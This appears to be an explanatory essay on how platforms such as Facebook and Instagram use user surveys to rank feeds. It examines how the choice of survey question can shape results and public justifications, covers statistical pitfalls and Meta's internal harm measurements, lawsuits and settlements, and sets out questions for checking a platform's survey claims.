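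An earlier project came closer to the missing test. In the WIRED article *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) described two years of work with Meta employees and several universities on a feed that would respond to people's feedback. Facebook users who chose to join would have their ranking adjusted over several months based on what they told the researchers. The outcome doesn't appear to have become public by December 2026. The study may have found nothing, changed course or never finished, and the lack of public results isn't evidence for any of these.

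### Two readings of the null results

Other experiments changed feeds much more than a survey term would. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed, turned off reshares for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded accounts. Fortune (2023) reports that turning off reshares significantly reduced political news and news from untrustworthy sources. But none of the three changes had a measurable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

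The simplest explanation is that feeds have little effect on how people feel or what they believe. Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with five statements, including "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". A new baby or a night shift affects that answer far more than the order of posts on Reddit does. Quitting social media also produces only small gains, which fits this explanation. If so, a platform may rank by survey answers to give people a feed they like better, but it shouldn't claim to be improving their lives.

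Alternatively, the experiments may have missed real effects. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding from null results that platforms have no effect on wellbeing or polarisation. Someone who has spent ten years on a platform may not change in three months, and averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Like Facebook's holdout test, the experiments also don't measure any effect that depends on everyone's feed changing together. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write more constructive posts.

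The first reading is right about what individual users should expect. The larger experiments make it unlikely that changing a person's feed raises their wellbeing by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation, on average, within months. A company that promises to make users noticeably happier is promising a larger effect than Facebook achieved in 2018.

Society-wide effects remain unmeasured, as the second reading holds, but that is no reason to assume they are good. In the clearest example on record, MSI, publishers and political parties adapted by becoming angrier. If a platform ranked posts by whether people found them worth their time, authors would adapt to that too, perhaps by writing more useful posts, or perhaps by opening their posts with claims about how useful they will be.

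To measure such effects, a platform would have to switch randomly chosen countries or regions to the new ranking and compare them with others. By September 2018 Facebook was using a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries, but it had picked them because the standard mix worked less well there, so comparing them with other countries would be misleading. Even with random selection, a test with 20 countries on each side would have only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them.

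### Why narrow experiences move when wellbeing does not

Platforms have had more success changing specific experiences than raising general wellbeing. When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. In 2020, users who had received Instagram's recent changes reported less severe bullying than a holdout group that hadn't, but they didn't report less bullying overall. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general wellbeing very hard to raise.

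One would expect this pattern even if the specific improvements do make people better off. Suppose a new ranking cuts the share of users who see bullying in a given week from 8% to 7%, and seeing it lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations. A platform needs about 11,000 answers per group to detect the fall in bullying. Average wellbeing rises by only 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003 standard deviations, which takes about 1.7 million answers per group to detect. On a platform with a billion users, the new ranking would spare ten million people a week from seeing bullying, but a survey of 100,000 people would almost certainly miss the effect on wellbeing.

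A platform can get around part of this problem by surveying the people it expects to help. Suppose a change raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users, such as people with an eating disorder who had been seeing many diet videos, and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect is 0.02, which takes 39,000 answers per group to detect. If the platform surveys only the affected tenth, it needs about 390 per group. It has to name the subgroup before looking at the results, because a team that checks 20 subgroups afterwards will probably find an apparent effect in at least one by chance. It may also need to know who has an eating disorder, which many users would rather keep private.

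Another platform at the workshop had sometimes seen broad measures change. It recommended testing large ranking changes and asking users about a whole session, as a middle step between asking about single posts and asking about life in general. A session question is close enough to the feed for a ranking change to affect the answer, and it can detect harms that build up over a visit, such as Dana's resentment at spending half an hour on clips that were each fine.

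## How picking the question can shape the result and its public defence

Answers to narrow survey questions often shift after a ranking change when answers to broad ones don't, so a team's results depend partly on what it asks. A team can also choose a question because it gives the answer the team wants. Suppose the company behind Dana's app already wants to demote posts about quarrels, which one of its classifiers flags as "heated". The team tests five questions on people who have just seen a flagged post and on people who have just seen some other post. In these invented results, the critical answer is "no" for the first two questions and "yes" for the other three.

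| Question | Critical answers, flagged posts | Critical answers, other posts |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you enjoy this post?" | 30% | 35% |
| "Was this post worth your time?" | 45% | 45% |
| "Do you want to see fewer posts like this?" | 32% | 30% |
| "Does this post make you angry?" | 25% | 15% |
| "Would this post make people angry?" | 65% | 20% |

The team keeps the last question, trains a model on the answers and demotes the posts that score badly. The company then says it is showing fewer heated posts because users reported that such posts make people angry. The statement is true, but the company leaves out that viewers enjoyed the flagged posts slightly more than other posts and were hardly more likely to want fewer of them. Nobody asked Dana, who laughed at the parking video and expected it to infuriate her brother, whether the company should show it less.

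Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had experimented with wording to find questions whose answers correlated with quality measures they already had. The researchers add in their workshop paper that a platform can use such experiments to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". They don't accuse the platforms at the workshop of doing this, and the platforms may have had better reasons for experimenting.

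### Why Facebook asked about the world

The workshop paper gives one example, a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. It cites a 2023 essay by Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, so the two publications amount to one source. Cunningham had worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, according to Glide Publishing Platform, a software company that serves publishers. He was well placed to hear how Facebook chose the question, and he may be one of the former employees himself. But the paper doesn't name the employees or say which other wordings Facebook tried, and the excerpt of the essay on the Integrity Institute's website doesn't mention the question.

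An internal Facebook document from 2020, which the workshop paper also cites, describes the question as "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". The document doesn't show that Facebook rejected other wordings because their answers were less convenient.

Facebook had also used the phrase earlier. In the year after the 2016 US election, Quartz reported that the company was asking users, in a box in the middle of their home screens, whether Facebook itself "is good for the world". Staff who later wanted a question about posts may simply have reused the wording. The two explanations are compatible, since staff could have reused the wording and then kept it because the answers tracked misinformation. The former employees' claim is plausible, but it is a second-hand account that no published data supports.

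### Cunningham's argument about sensitive content

Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* explains why a platform might want such a question by separating low-quality content from sensitive content. Low-quality content such as clickbait, spam and misleading headlines gets clicks but gives people a poor experience, so demoting it improves retention. Sensitive content such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech also gets clicks, but it typically brings people back. Platforms have often asked users directly what they think of sensitive content. The results were mixed, and platforms were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about it.

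Platforms still want less of this content because it causes trouble with advertisers, app stores, the media, politicians, and their own staff and investors. But they also get into trouble when they judge what is too sensitive, especially in politics. Cunningham concludes that they prefer to reduce such content indirectly, using proxies that correlate with sensitivity, and to justify their decisions by citing retention or user preferences.

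He formalises the argument with covariances, which measure how far two properties of posts vary together. To see how an indirect demotion works, suppose a platform fills its feed with the top tenth of posts by predicted survey answer, and both the predictions and the sensitivity of posts are normally distributed. The average sensitivity of the feed then changes by 1.755 standard deviations times the correlation between the two. A correlation of −0.3 lowers it by about 0.53 standard deviations, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. A team can therefore make its feed less partisan without any term for partisanship if it finds a question whose predicted answers correlate negatively with it.

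A survey also helps the team win arguments inside the company. In a passage that Glide Publishing Platform quotes, Cunningham writes that "hard-headed engineers" often see engagement as the user's real preference and consider it paternalistic to evaluate quality. A demotion is harder to call paternalistic if users appear to have asked for it.

The evidence on what users think of sensitive posts is less clear than the argument needs. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users were less keen to see the political tweets the algorithm picked than those in a chronological feed. Both suggest that people don't much like the sensitive posts that engagement ranking favours. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people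 said they wanted, the feed also became less angry, partisan and hostile. But this was mostly because the re-ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side and tweets from the other side, so people may mind hostility less when it is aimed at their opponents. Zuckerberg's remark is weak evidence because he was publicly defending the decision to demote such posts, and he appealed to the kind of user preference that Cunningham describes.

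Platforms care about how a decision will look. Before Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, staff asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend. In 2021 the company began to reduce political content after both user surveys and criticism of how protesters had used Facebook to organise before the attack on the US Capitol. Users may well have wanted less politics, but an outsider can't tell whether Facebook would have made the change for that reason alone.

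### Validation and permission

A team that chooses the question wording whose answers best track its quality measure may just be measuring carefully. People who design psychological tests routinely write more questions than they need and drop those that don't track what they want to measure. A question that gets the same answers for true and false posts can't help a platform find misinformation.

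A question's wording can also bring out views that clicks don't show. Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the workshop paper, make this case in a podcast interview, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024). Stray says a well-chosen wording can capture subtle things about what matters to people and makes for a better experience. Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, distinguishes what people want from what they "want to want". People often say they would like more informative posts even though they click on worse ones. On this view, a team that rejects "Did you enjoy this post?" may be looking for a more considered answer. Iyer also says a platform is still making a choice if it leaves its engagement formula alone.

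Survey answers can correct staff too. Suppose the "heated" classifier flags 1,000 posts, 200 of them in a regional dialect. Only 15% of people who see the dialect posts say the post is hostile, compared with 60% of those who see the others. The team can learn from this gap that its classifier mistakes the dialect for hostility, but only if it considers that the classifier may be wrong. If it blames the survey question for every disagreement, it will reword the question and leave the classifier's mistake in place.

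Validation is most convincing when the standard for comparison comes from outside the team. For news sites, expert ratings can be that standard. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* compared six sets of them, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into scores for 11,520 sites. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* used an outside standard for individual articles. The researchers got 796 links from Facebook, removed those that were dead or made no factual claim in the headline or opening, and randomly chose 207 of the rest. Professional fact-checkers rated all 207 for comparison with ordinary people, who each rated 20. Facebook's models had helped to select the links, but they didn't decide which articles were accurate.

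There are no such experts for parking disputes. If the team compares survey answers about the parking video with its own classifier's output, agreement shows only that the answers match what the team already believed.

Even a perfect measure of misinformation wouldn't settle what users want. If answers to the "good for the world" question track misinformation, Facebook can use them to find it. But Facebook can't then cite the same agreement as evidence that users support its policy, because it chose the question for that agreement. Users who help identify false posts haven't necessarily given Facebook permission to demote them, so a survey chosen to find such posts offers little evidence of that permission.

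A useful test of whether a platform is listening to users is whether it would have acted on the opposite survey answer. Facebook's 2015 survey about viral stories comes close to passing, because a viral post kept its rank if people preferred it. Of the platforms that Cunningham describes as disappointed, any that dropped a planned demotion because users liked the posts would pass, while any that kept the demotion and looked for another question would fail.

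Platforms shouldn't always rank or moderate content by survey answers. A false cancer cure can kill people, so a platform should demote posts promoting one no matter how many viewers call them inspiring. It should then give its real reason for demoting them, which is that the cure doesn't work.

### Twenty questions and one match

Trying many questions also makes a supportive answer weaker evidence. Suppose a single question has an 80% chance of supporting a demotion that users want and a 20% chance of supporting one they don't. If the team asks only that question, support is four times as likely when users want the demotion. If it asks five such questions, with independent results, and reports any that supports the plan, it will almost always find one when users want the demotion, but it will also find one 67% of the time when they don't (1 − 0.8⁵). Support is then only about 1.5 times as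 likely when users want the demotion. Anyone told about only one of the five questions will give the result far too much weight.

Some matches will be pure chance. Suppose 20 questions have nothing to do with the team's quality measure, and the team tests each one at the 5% level, which means that an unrelated question has a 5% chance of looking related. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is:

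1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Half of these false links would run the wrong way, with users seeming to prefer the posts the team wants to demote. The chance of at least one false link in the team's preferred direction is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Both figures assume that the 20 results are independent. The chance would be lower for 20 small variations on one question, because their results would tend to be similar.

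A stricter threshold mostly solves this problem. If the team divides the 5% threshold by its 20 questions and tests each at 0.25%, the chance of any false match falls back to about 5%. Retesting on a new sample also works, because an unrelated question that passed by luck has a 2.5% chance of passing again in the same direction at the 5% threshold.

For a large platform, though, chance is the smaller problem. If the team compares answers with its quality measure across 400 posts, the highest correlation among 20 unrelated questions will typically be about 0.09. Across 40,000 posts, it will be about 0.009, which is too small to mistake for agreement. In the table of five questions, the gap between 65% and 20% would appear again in any new sample, because people do expect quarrels to make others angry. Testing on new data can expose a chance result, but it can't show that the team chose a question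 about other people's anger to justify a claim about what viewers want.

### When the yardstick is return

A growth team can run the same search using retention instead of a quality measure. How well survey answers predict retention depends partly on the question's wording, so a company with several wordings can keep the one whose answers best predict whether users return. Of Meta's three questions, the one about intention to return was, unsurprisingly, the best predictor of next-day use.

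Suppose a company could somehow observe how much each post benefits the people who see it, and compared two questions.

| | Correlation with benefit | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "Likely to return for more" | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the company showed only the top tenth of posts by the answer to "worth your time", average benefit would rise by 1.05 standard deviations and the score for return by 0.18. With the return question, both would rise by 0.53. A real company can't observe benefit, so it would see only that the return question raises return about three times as much. It would adopt that question and lose about half of the gain in benefit without noticing. If it then called the predicted answer "value", it would be using the word to mean that people come back.

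Stray tells Hendrix that there is "a pretty good argument" that people who come back over months or years get something out of a product. That is a fair reason to include return in the ranking score, but it doesn't justify describing a forecast of return as the user's judgement of a post, particularly when the company would have dropped the survey question if its answers had predicted return poorly.

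### Facebook's two-question trust survey

In January 2018 Facebook announced that News Feed would favour news sources its users trusted. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey* then published the whole survey. The questionnaire asked whether people recognised each website on a list, yes or no, and how much they trusted each one, from "entirely" to "not at all". A Facebook spokesperson confirmed that this was the only version in use and that the company had written the questions itself.

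Zuckerberg was open about why users should decide. Facebook could have judged publishers itself, but he wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that this was "not something we're comfortable with". The company had also considered using outside experts, but he thought that would probably not solve the problem of objectivity. According to Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018), he said the change would not affect the amount of news but would shift the balance towards sources "determined to be trusted by the community". Facebook's approach resembles Cunningham's description of a platform that wants a result without making the judgement, except that Facebook said so publicly.

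Journalists ridiculed the survey for being short, though its other faults were more serious. According to Poynter (2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, replied that complicated surveys can confuse people and bias the results. Steven Smith, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Poynter that asking many users about randomly selected sites was "not a bad strategy".

How Facebook scored the answers mattered more than the survey's length. It threw out trust ratings from people who didn't recognise a source, because Mosseri thought it "not even worth asking" them. Nieman Lab (2018) described a study by David Rand and Gordon Pennycook that tested this rule on about 1,000 people in the United States. They found that not having heard of a site is a useful sign that it is untrustworthy, and that leaving out people who don't recognise a site "dramatically reduces the difference"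 in trust ratings between mainstream outlets and hyperpartisan or fake ones.

An invented survey of 1,000 people shows why, if 2% of those who don't recognise a site say they trust it anyway.

| Site | People who recognise it | Trust among those people | Trust among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 900 | 60% | 54% |
| Hoax site | 50 | 50% | 4% |
| Accurate trade journal | 50 | 90% | 6% |

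Under Facebook's rule, the trade journal ranks first and the hoax site is only ten points behind the newspaper. Counting every respondent lowers both the hoax site and the trade journal, even though the survey answers are the same. A company could truthfully say that either list reflects what the community trusts.

When Facebook ranked publishers by trust, it looked for common ground between different groups rather than just average trust, partly to prevent polarisation. A source that many people trusted might still not rank highly if those people were a narrow group of supporters. Mosseri said the score was "not just a popularity contest", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Seeking common ground is a defensible aim, but Facebook's staff chose it, and nobody answering the two questions could have known that their answers would serve it.

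Zuckerberg also had a good idea of which outlets would score well. In an interview with Klein (2018), he said that people who don't read the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times typically still consider them good, trustworthy journalism, while people who don't read fringe blogs often distrust them. Klein, who started out as a blogger, objected that this would bring "a huge return to incumbency". The Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?* likewise suggested that trust scores could favour long-established brands over tabloids and outlets that began online, although these often do good journalism too.

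Checking a trust measure against familiar cases, such as newspapers expected to score well, is ordinary validation. A measure that put a known hoax site above every newspaper would probably be broken. Rand and Pennycook's later results also support the basic idea of asking users, because ratings by a politically balanced group of ordinary people had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But it is hard to believe that Facebook would have promoted a hoax site if users had trusted it most. Facebook could use the survey to choose between respectable publishers, but would presumably have overruled it on the others.

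In a 2018 interview with Thompson of WIRED, Mosseri said that broad trust improved the quality of information but did "very little, if anything" to stop a hoax going viral. The trust scores applied only in the United States, and only to publishers with enough data. He thought Facebook could appropriately favour news that was informative, broadly trusted or local, but not an ideology or a style of writing. Trust scores let the company act on quality within those limits, although choosing between trust among readers and trust across political groups can still favour one publisher over another.

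### Whether explanations make demotions legitimate

Users see a demotion as legitimate if they accept how the platform made the decision, even when they dislike the result. Cunningham and colleagues note that surveys can make demotions more legitimate, either by letting users say what they consider low quality or by showing that the platform's existing measures are right. A platform could perhaps gain the same acceptance by explaining its decisions openly.

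An internal Facebook paper from September 2020, which Cameron and colleagues list as "Demotions Transparency Does Not A Priori Increase Legitimacy", argues that telling people more about demotions won't necessarily help them see the demotions as justified. Its opening, quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook ranking 'too complex' to be understood*, says that people "fail to understand the idea of demotions out of context", however the company frames it, and that the concept is "too complex".

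If that is right, companies have a reason to say "you told us you didn't want this" instead, because anyone can understand it. The paper's argument is about explanations in general, though, and doesn't show that an appeal to surveys works any better. A person whose post has lost most of its audience may not be comforted to learn that strangers disliked it. An explanation can also fail because the policy is unfair, even when people understand it. Dana would understand that the company demoted her favourite video because she said it might annoy someone else, and she would be right to object.

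Facebook published more about its demotions in September 2021, when it released the first public version of its Content Distribution Guidelines. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) called this the first comprehensive set of ranking policies from any internet platform, but criticized Facebook for still not adequately explaining how its ranking worked or whether the demotions had reduced the spread of harmful posts. A list of what a platform demotes also doesn't tell users which survey questions the platform tried before choosing one.

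### Safeguards on the choice of question

The simplest safeguard is to keep a list of every wording the team tried, including those it dropped early, along with the results, and to publish the list whenever the company cites the survey. In the example of the heated posts, readers would see that "Would this post make people angry?" was the only one of five questions that most viewers of flagged posts answered critically. The team may have a good reason to drop a question, such as people misunderstanding it, but it should write down that reason before it compares the answers with its quality measure.

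The team should also decide in advance what it will do with each possible result. Milli and colleagues registered their Twitter experiment before running it, and a platform could do the same internally by giving a short plan to people outside the team. For the heated posts, the plan might say that the company will demote them by 30% if at least half of their viewers want fewer such posts and that share is at least ten percentage points higher than for other posts. Otherwise, the company will drop the demotion or announce it as its own policy. With 32% for heated posts and 30% for other posts, the demotion would fail both tests, and the team couldn't quietly switch to a question about other people's anger.

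Once a team has picked a wording, it needs to test it on new posts and new respondents, preferably against outside ratings, to check that any match wasn't due to chance. A wording can match reliably and still measure the wrong thing, so the team should also ask a direct question alongside it, such as whether viewers want fewer posts of this kind. If the team changes the wording after seeing the new answers, it has to test the revised wording on another fresh sample.

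Vague questions need a further check on what people meant. Someone might call a report about a famine "bad for the world" because the famine is bad, rather than the report. *What on social media is bad for the world?*, from the newsletter psychoftech, describes an outside survey in which people who had seen something they considered bad for the world answered two follow-up questions, about which topics it concerned and what effects they thought it had. A platform could put the same questions to a few thousand respondents before training a demotion model on everyone's answers.

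Finally, platforms should tell respondents what their answers will do. One line under the question would be enough, such as "We use answers like yours to show some posts to fewer people." The drawback is that some people will then call an opponent's post bad to get it demoted. A platform can measure how the line changes answers by showing it to a random half of respondents. Suppose 60% call a set of posts bad for the world without the line and 40% do with it. Some of the 60% evidently disapproved of the posts but didn't want the platform to demote them, so the company shouldn't claim their support for doing so.

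## Checking a platform's survey claims from outside

A regulator or journalist usually sees only what a company publishes about its surveys, such as a help page, a blog post or sometimes a paper. Outsiders can still learn a lot by comparing those documents, working out what each percentage is a percentage of, and asking users directly.

### What platforms disclose

Meta publishes more than most companies, but its pages give different impressions of the role surveys play in the same feed. Its page about how Facebook ranks posts from friends, groups and Pages says that Meta asks people whether posts were "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated on 24 June 2026, covers the same posts and lists ten significant predictions, including whether a user will scroll past a post, click "Show more" or open the list of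 people who liked it. None of the ten is a predicted survey answer, and none of the signals listed under them mentions a survey.

Both pages can be accurate, because the June page covers only "some of the significant" predictions. But an outsider can't tell whether Meta has dropped the survey term, reduced its weight or just left it off the list.

Meta also says it shares less about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts because bad actors could abuse the details. That is a good reason to keep a spam filter's triggers secret, but not to withhold a survey's response rate, which would hardly help a spammer.

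X has published the code for its main feed, so outsiders can inspect its formula more closely than those of the other two companies. But X doesn't rank by survey answers, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the published version is the one running today. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that Pinterest asks users about "inspiration" and "personal relevance" and treats the answers as a proxy for long-term value, but this second-hand summary gives no full question, response rate or result.

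Minnesota has a law on disclosing how platforms assess users' views of content quality, but the effect of such a law depends on how much detail it requires. Meta's sentence about "worth your time" already describes the company's approach in general terms, yet it gives outsiders nothing to check. A requirement to publish each survey's wording, response rate and weight in the ranking score would be much harder to meet. Anyone relying on the Minnesota law should check its current status, since companies often challenge state social media laws in court.

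### Three ways to measure one harm

A company can also mislead by choosing which measure to publish. The best-documented example is Meta's measurement of bullying and other bad experiences, which Arturo Bejar describes in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023). Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety as an engineering director until 2015, then returned as a consultant at Instagram from 2019 to 2021.

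Meta measures rule-breaking by prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. In its internal Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), it instead asked people what they had seen or experienced. In 2021, Instagram ran a more detailed survey based on its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

| | Prevalence | TRIPS | BEEF survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Views | People | People |
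| Who decides what counts | Meta, using its rules | The person answering | The person answering |
| Time window | The period Meta reports on | The past 7 days | The past 7 days |
| What it leaves out | Harm that breaks no rule | Which post was responsible | Age, for people who had no bad experience |

TRIPS covered problems such as nudity, hate speech, bullying and clickbait. For each problem, it estimated how many people had encountered it, how many had only heard about it from others, and how intense the experience was for those who had encountered it. The survey team also offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", because people who wanted to mention an older incident might otherwise have said it happened in the past week.

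On 5 October 2021, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg about the gap between prevalence and TRIPS. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days. About 1% of those people reported it to Instagram, and 2% of those who did had the content taken down. At those rates, about 102 of every million users would have had a bad experience, reported it and had the content removed.

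Part of the gap comes from the units. In a hypothetical example, 0.05% of views, or one in 2,000, are of bullying that breaks the rules. Dana watches 98 videos a week, so if the bullying is spread evenly, she has about a 5% chance of seeing any that week (1 − 0.9995⁹⁸). Her brother watches 980, so his chance is about 39%. A company could truthfully report that 99.95% of views were free of bullying while more than a third of its heaviest users saw some in a given week.

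Prevalence also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If 1,000 people each view 500 posts a week, 0.05% of their views comes to 250. Those views could come from 250 people who each see one bullying post, or from 25 people who each see ten. Each person in the second group is probably much worse off.

The rest of the gap comes from definitions. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." It upset her deeply, but by Bejar's account it came nowhere near breaking the rules, so it would not add to prevalence however many people saw it. An earlier Facebook study, using data from 2018, found that two in five users had an experience they considered bad in any given week. Users also rated posts that came close to breaking the rules as just as harmful as posts that did.

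Bejar told Zuckerberg that the company didn't know how much of the content that people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its rules. He asked what would happen if enforcement reached only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people. Meta could have measured that share by asking survey respondents to identify the post they had in mind, then having its reviewers judge a sample of those posts against its rules. The TRIPS team hoped to link answers to specific posts within two years.

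The surveys also have faults. "Bad or harmful" is broad, people who have had a bad week online may be more likely to answer, and someone might call fair criticism harassment. The 51% therefore doesn't prove that half of Instagram's users saw rule-breaking content, though a low prevalence doesn't prove that most of them had a good week either.

### A wrong denominator in a primary document

Bejar's email also said that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in the past week, 39.4% had compared themselves negatively with others, and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. These figures overstate the rates among everyone that age, because the survey asked for people's ages only after they had reported a bad experience. Each percentage is a share of the teenagers who reported at least one.

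Bejar explains this in his notes and says he later obtained the adjusted figures. If 51% of 13- to 15-year-olds had a bad experience, the same share as among all users, the three figures would be about 11%, 20% and 12%. The true rates could be higher or lower, because teenagers may differ from other users. A journalist who copied the figures from the email without reading the notes might report roughly twice the real rate of bullying, even though the source was a genuine internal document.

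Counting users' reports wouldn't be enough to verify a platform's survey claims. When Facebook worked with Yale researchers on its reporting tools, they held focus groups with 50 students aged 13 to 15, who associated the word "report" with authority and getting into trouble. Many children who need help may therefore never report anything. Many of the reports that platforms do receive are also about smaller problems. Of 721,670 photo reports from 13- and 14-year-olds in late 2012, 71% were from children who just wanted to remove their own tag or flag spam, and only about 2.6% were from children who said the photo was harmful and might affect their reputation.

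### The gap in court

Several US states have sued Meta for misleading the public about how safe its platforms are. Massachusetts accuses executives of making reassuring statements that the company's internal data contradicted. Meta argued that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, barred the case.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected that argument on 10 April 2026 in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 doesn't block the deception claims because they concern Meta's own statements. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't protect a company that misstates what users told it in a survey.

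The court took the state's allegations as true to decide this question, so the ruling isn't a finding that Meta deceived anyone. A Meta spokesperson made the same point in *SJC* (2026), a news report on the decision, and said the evidence would show the company's "longstanding commitment to supporting young people".

The internal surveys came up again in a federal trial that began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. According to the California Attorney General, the states alleged that Meta had misled families about the existence and severity of the risks to children. EPIC, a US privacy group, says the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) describes Bejar's testimony that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged.

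The trial ended in its second week without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge signed the agreement the same day, 26 August. The agreement limits teenagers' daily use and hides like counts by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The settlement is a reason to take the internal surveys seriously, but companies settle for many reasons, and the court never decided whether prevalence was a misleading measure to publish.

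In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists privacy, hate speech and misinformation among the subjects. The penalty was $25 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). The case shows that inaccurate public statements can be very expensive, but because the findings concern particular statements, they don't create a general rule on which measure of harm a company must publish.

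### What independent surveys can confirm

Outsiders can survey a platform's users without waiting for a lawsuit. The University of Southern California's Neely Center, for example, surveys people about their experiences on social media. Companies have no say in which questions independent researchers drop. These researchers can also ask users of several platforms the same question, keep the wording fixed for years, and include people who have left a platform.

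Surveys like these are good at measuring how common an experience is. In a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen Instagram users, an estimate of 51% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. If Instagram said that only 10% of its users had a bad experience each week, an outside survey with similar wording could show that the claim was badly wrong.

They are much worse at detecting the effects of a ranking change. Suppose 30% of people give a platform's videos a high rating, and a new model raises that share to 31.6%, a relative gain of 5.4%, which is what Meta reported for Reels. Two surveys of 2,000 different people each would probably miss the change, because the margin of error on the difference would be 2.8 points. Even if the ratings rose by ten points, the researchers couldn't tell whether the new model was responsible, because they wouldn't know who had received it. Ratings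 might have risen because an election ended or the angriest users left.

General surveys can't connect an answer to a particular post. Researchers can make that connection by collecting posts from people's feeds and asking them about each one, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. This lets them check whether the posts a platform ranks highly are ones people say they want. They still can't isolate the effect of the survey term in the ranking formula, because only the company can switch that term off.

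### Ten questions for a survey claim

Meta described its survey model for Reels in a January 2026 engineering post. The table applies ten questions to that post, and the same questions would suit any platform's survey claims.

| Question | What Meta states | What Meta leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly did people see? | A question about whether the video matched their interests, on a 1–5 scale | Which of its two wordings people saw, and the labels on the scale |
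| 2. Who was asked, and how many answered? | Randomly chosen viewing sessions, with thousands of answers a day | The response rate |
| 3. How did the company correct for who answered? | It weighted answers for sampling and nonresponse bias | The characteristics it used, and how far the results moved |
| 4. Which other questions did it try? | Nothing | Any rejected wordings and their results |
| 5. How accurate are the predictions? | Accuracy of 71.5%, with precision and recall | Results by language, topic or type of user |
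| 6. How much do they affect ranking? | A "modest boost" for high predictions, and demotion for low ones | The weights, and how many videos move |
| 7. How large and long was the test? | More than 10 million users | The duration, group sizes and margins of error |
| 8. What were the levels before the change? | High ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84% | The share of high and low ratings at the start |
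| 9. Did anything improve that the model wasn't trained on? | Engagement, retention and rule violations | A figure for retention, and any measure of wellbeing |
| 10. What got worse or stayed the same? | Nothing | Any unfavourable or null result |

The post does fairly well on the first few questions, since many companies that mention surveys give no wording. Meta also refers readers to a paper for full details, so an outsider should look there before accusing the company of hiding something.

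Question 1 is worth asking even when the survey's wording is public, because a company can describe the answers as measuring something else. Meta asked people how well a video matched their interests, but later in the post it says the model gives the probability that a user "is satisfied with a video".

The answer to question 8 can determine whether a result is important or trivial. A 6.84% fall in low ratings would remove about 27 per 1,000 answers if 400 were low before the change, but only about three if 40 were. The 0.34% fall in "integrity violations" is even harder to interpret because Meta doesn't say whether it counted views, posts or people. If it counted views, and 0.05% of them were of rule-breaking content beforehand, the new model would prevent 170 such views in every 100 million.

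Question 10 matters because companies usually publish their successes, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that the measured effects of winning experiments tend to be too high. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model. Each truly raises retention by 0.01 percentage points, and each result has a standard error of 0.02 points. The version with the best result will show an average gain of about 0.047 points, nearly five times the real one. The team can correct this by testing the winner again on different users. Outsiders should ask whether the published figure comes from the test that picked the winner or from a later one.

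An outsider who can get only two more answers from Meta should ask for the survey's response rate and the other survey questions it tried. Neither answer would reveal anything personal about users or help anyone manipulate the feed. If the response rate was low, correcting for differences between people who answered and people who didn't would be much more important. A list of rejected questions could show whether Meta also asked people if the videos were worth their time.

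Based on the post, a journalist could fairly write that Meta tested a new ranking model on more than 10 million people, and that they rated videos as better matches for their interests. Writing that "Facebook users are happier with Reels" would go too far, because Meta doesn't report asking users about happiness.
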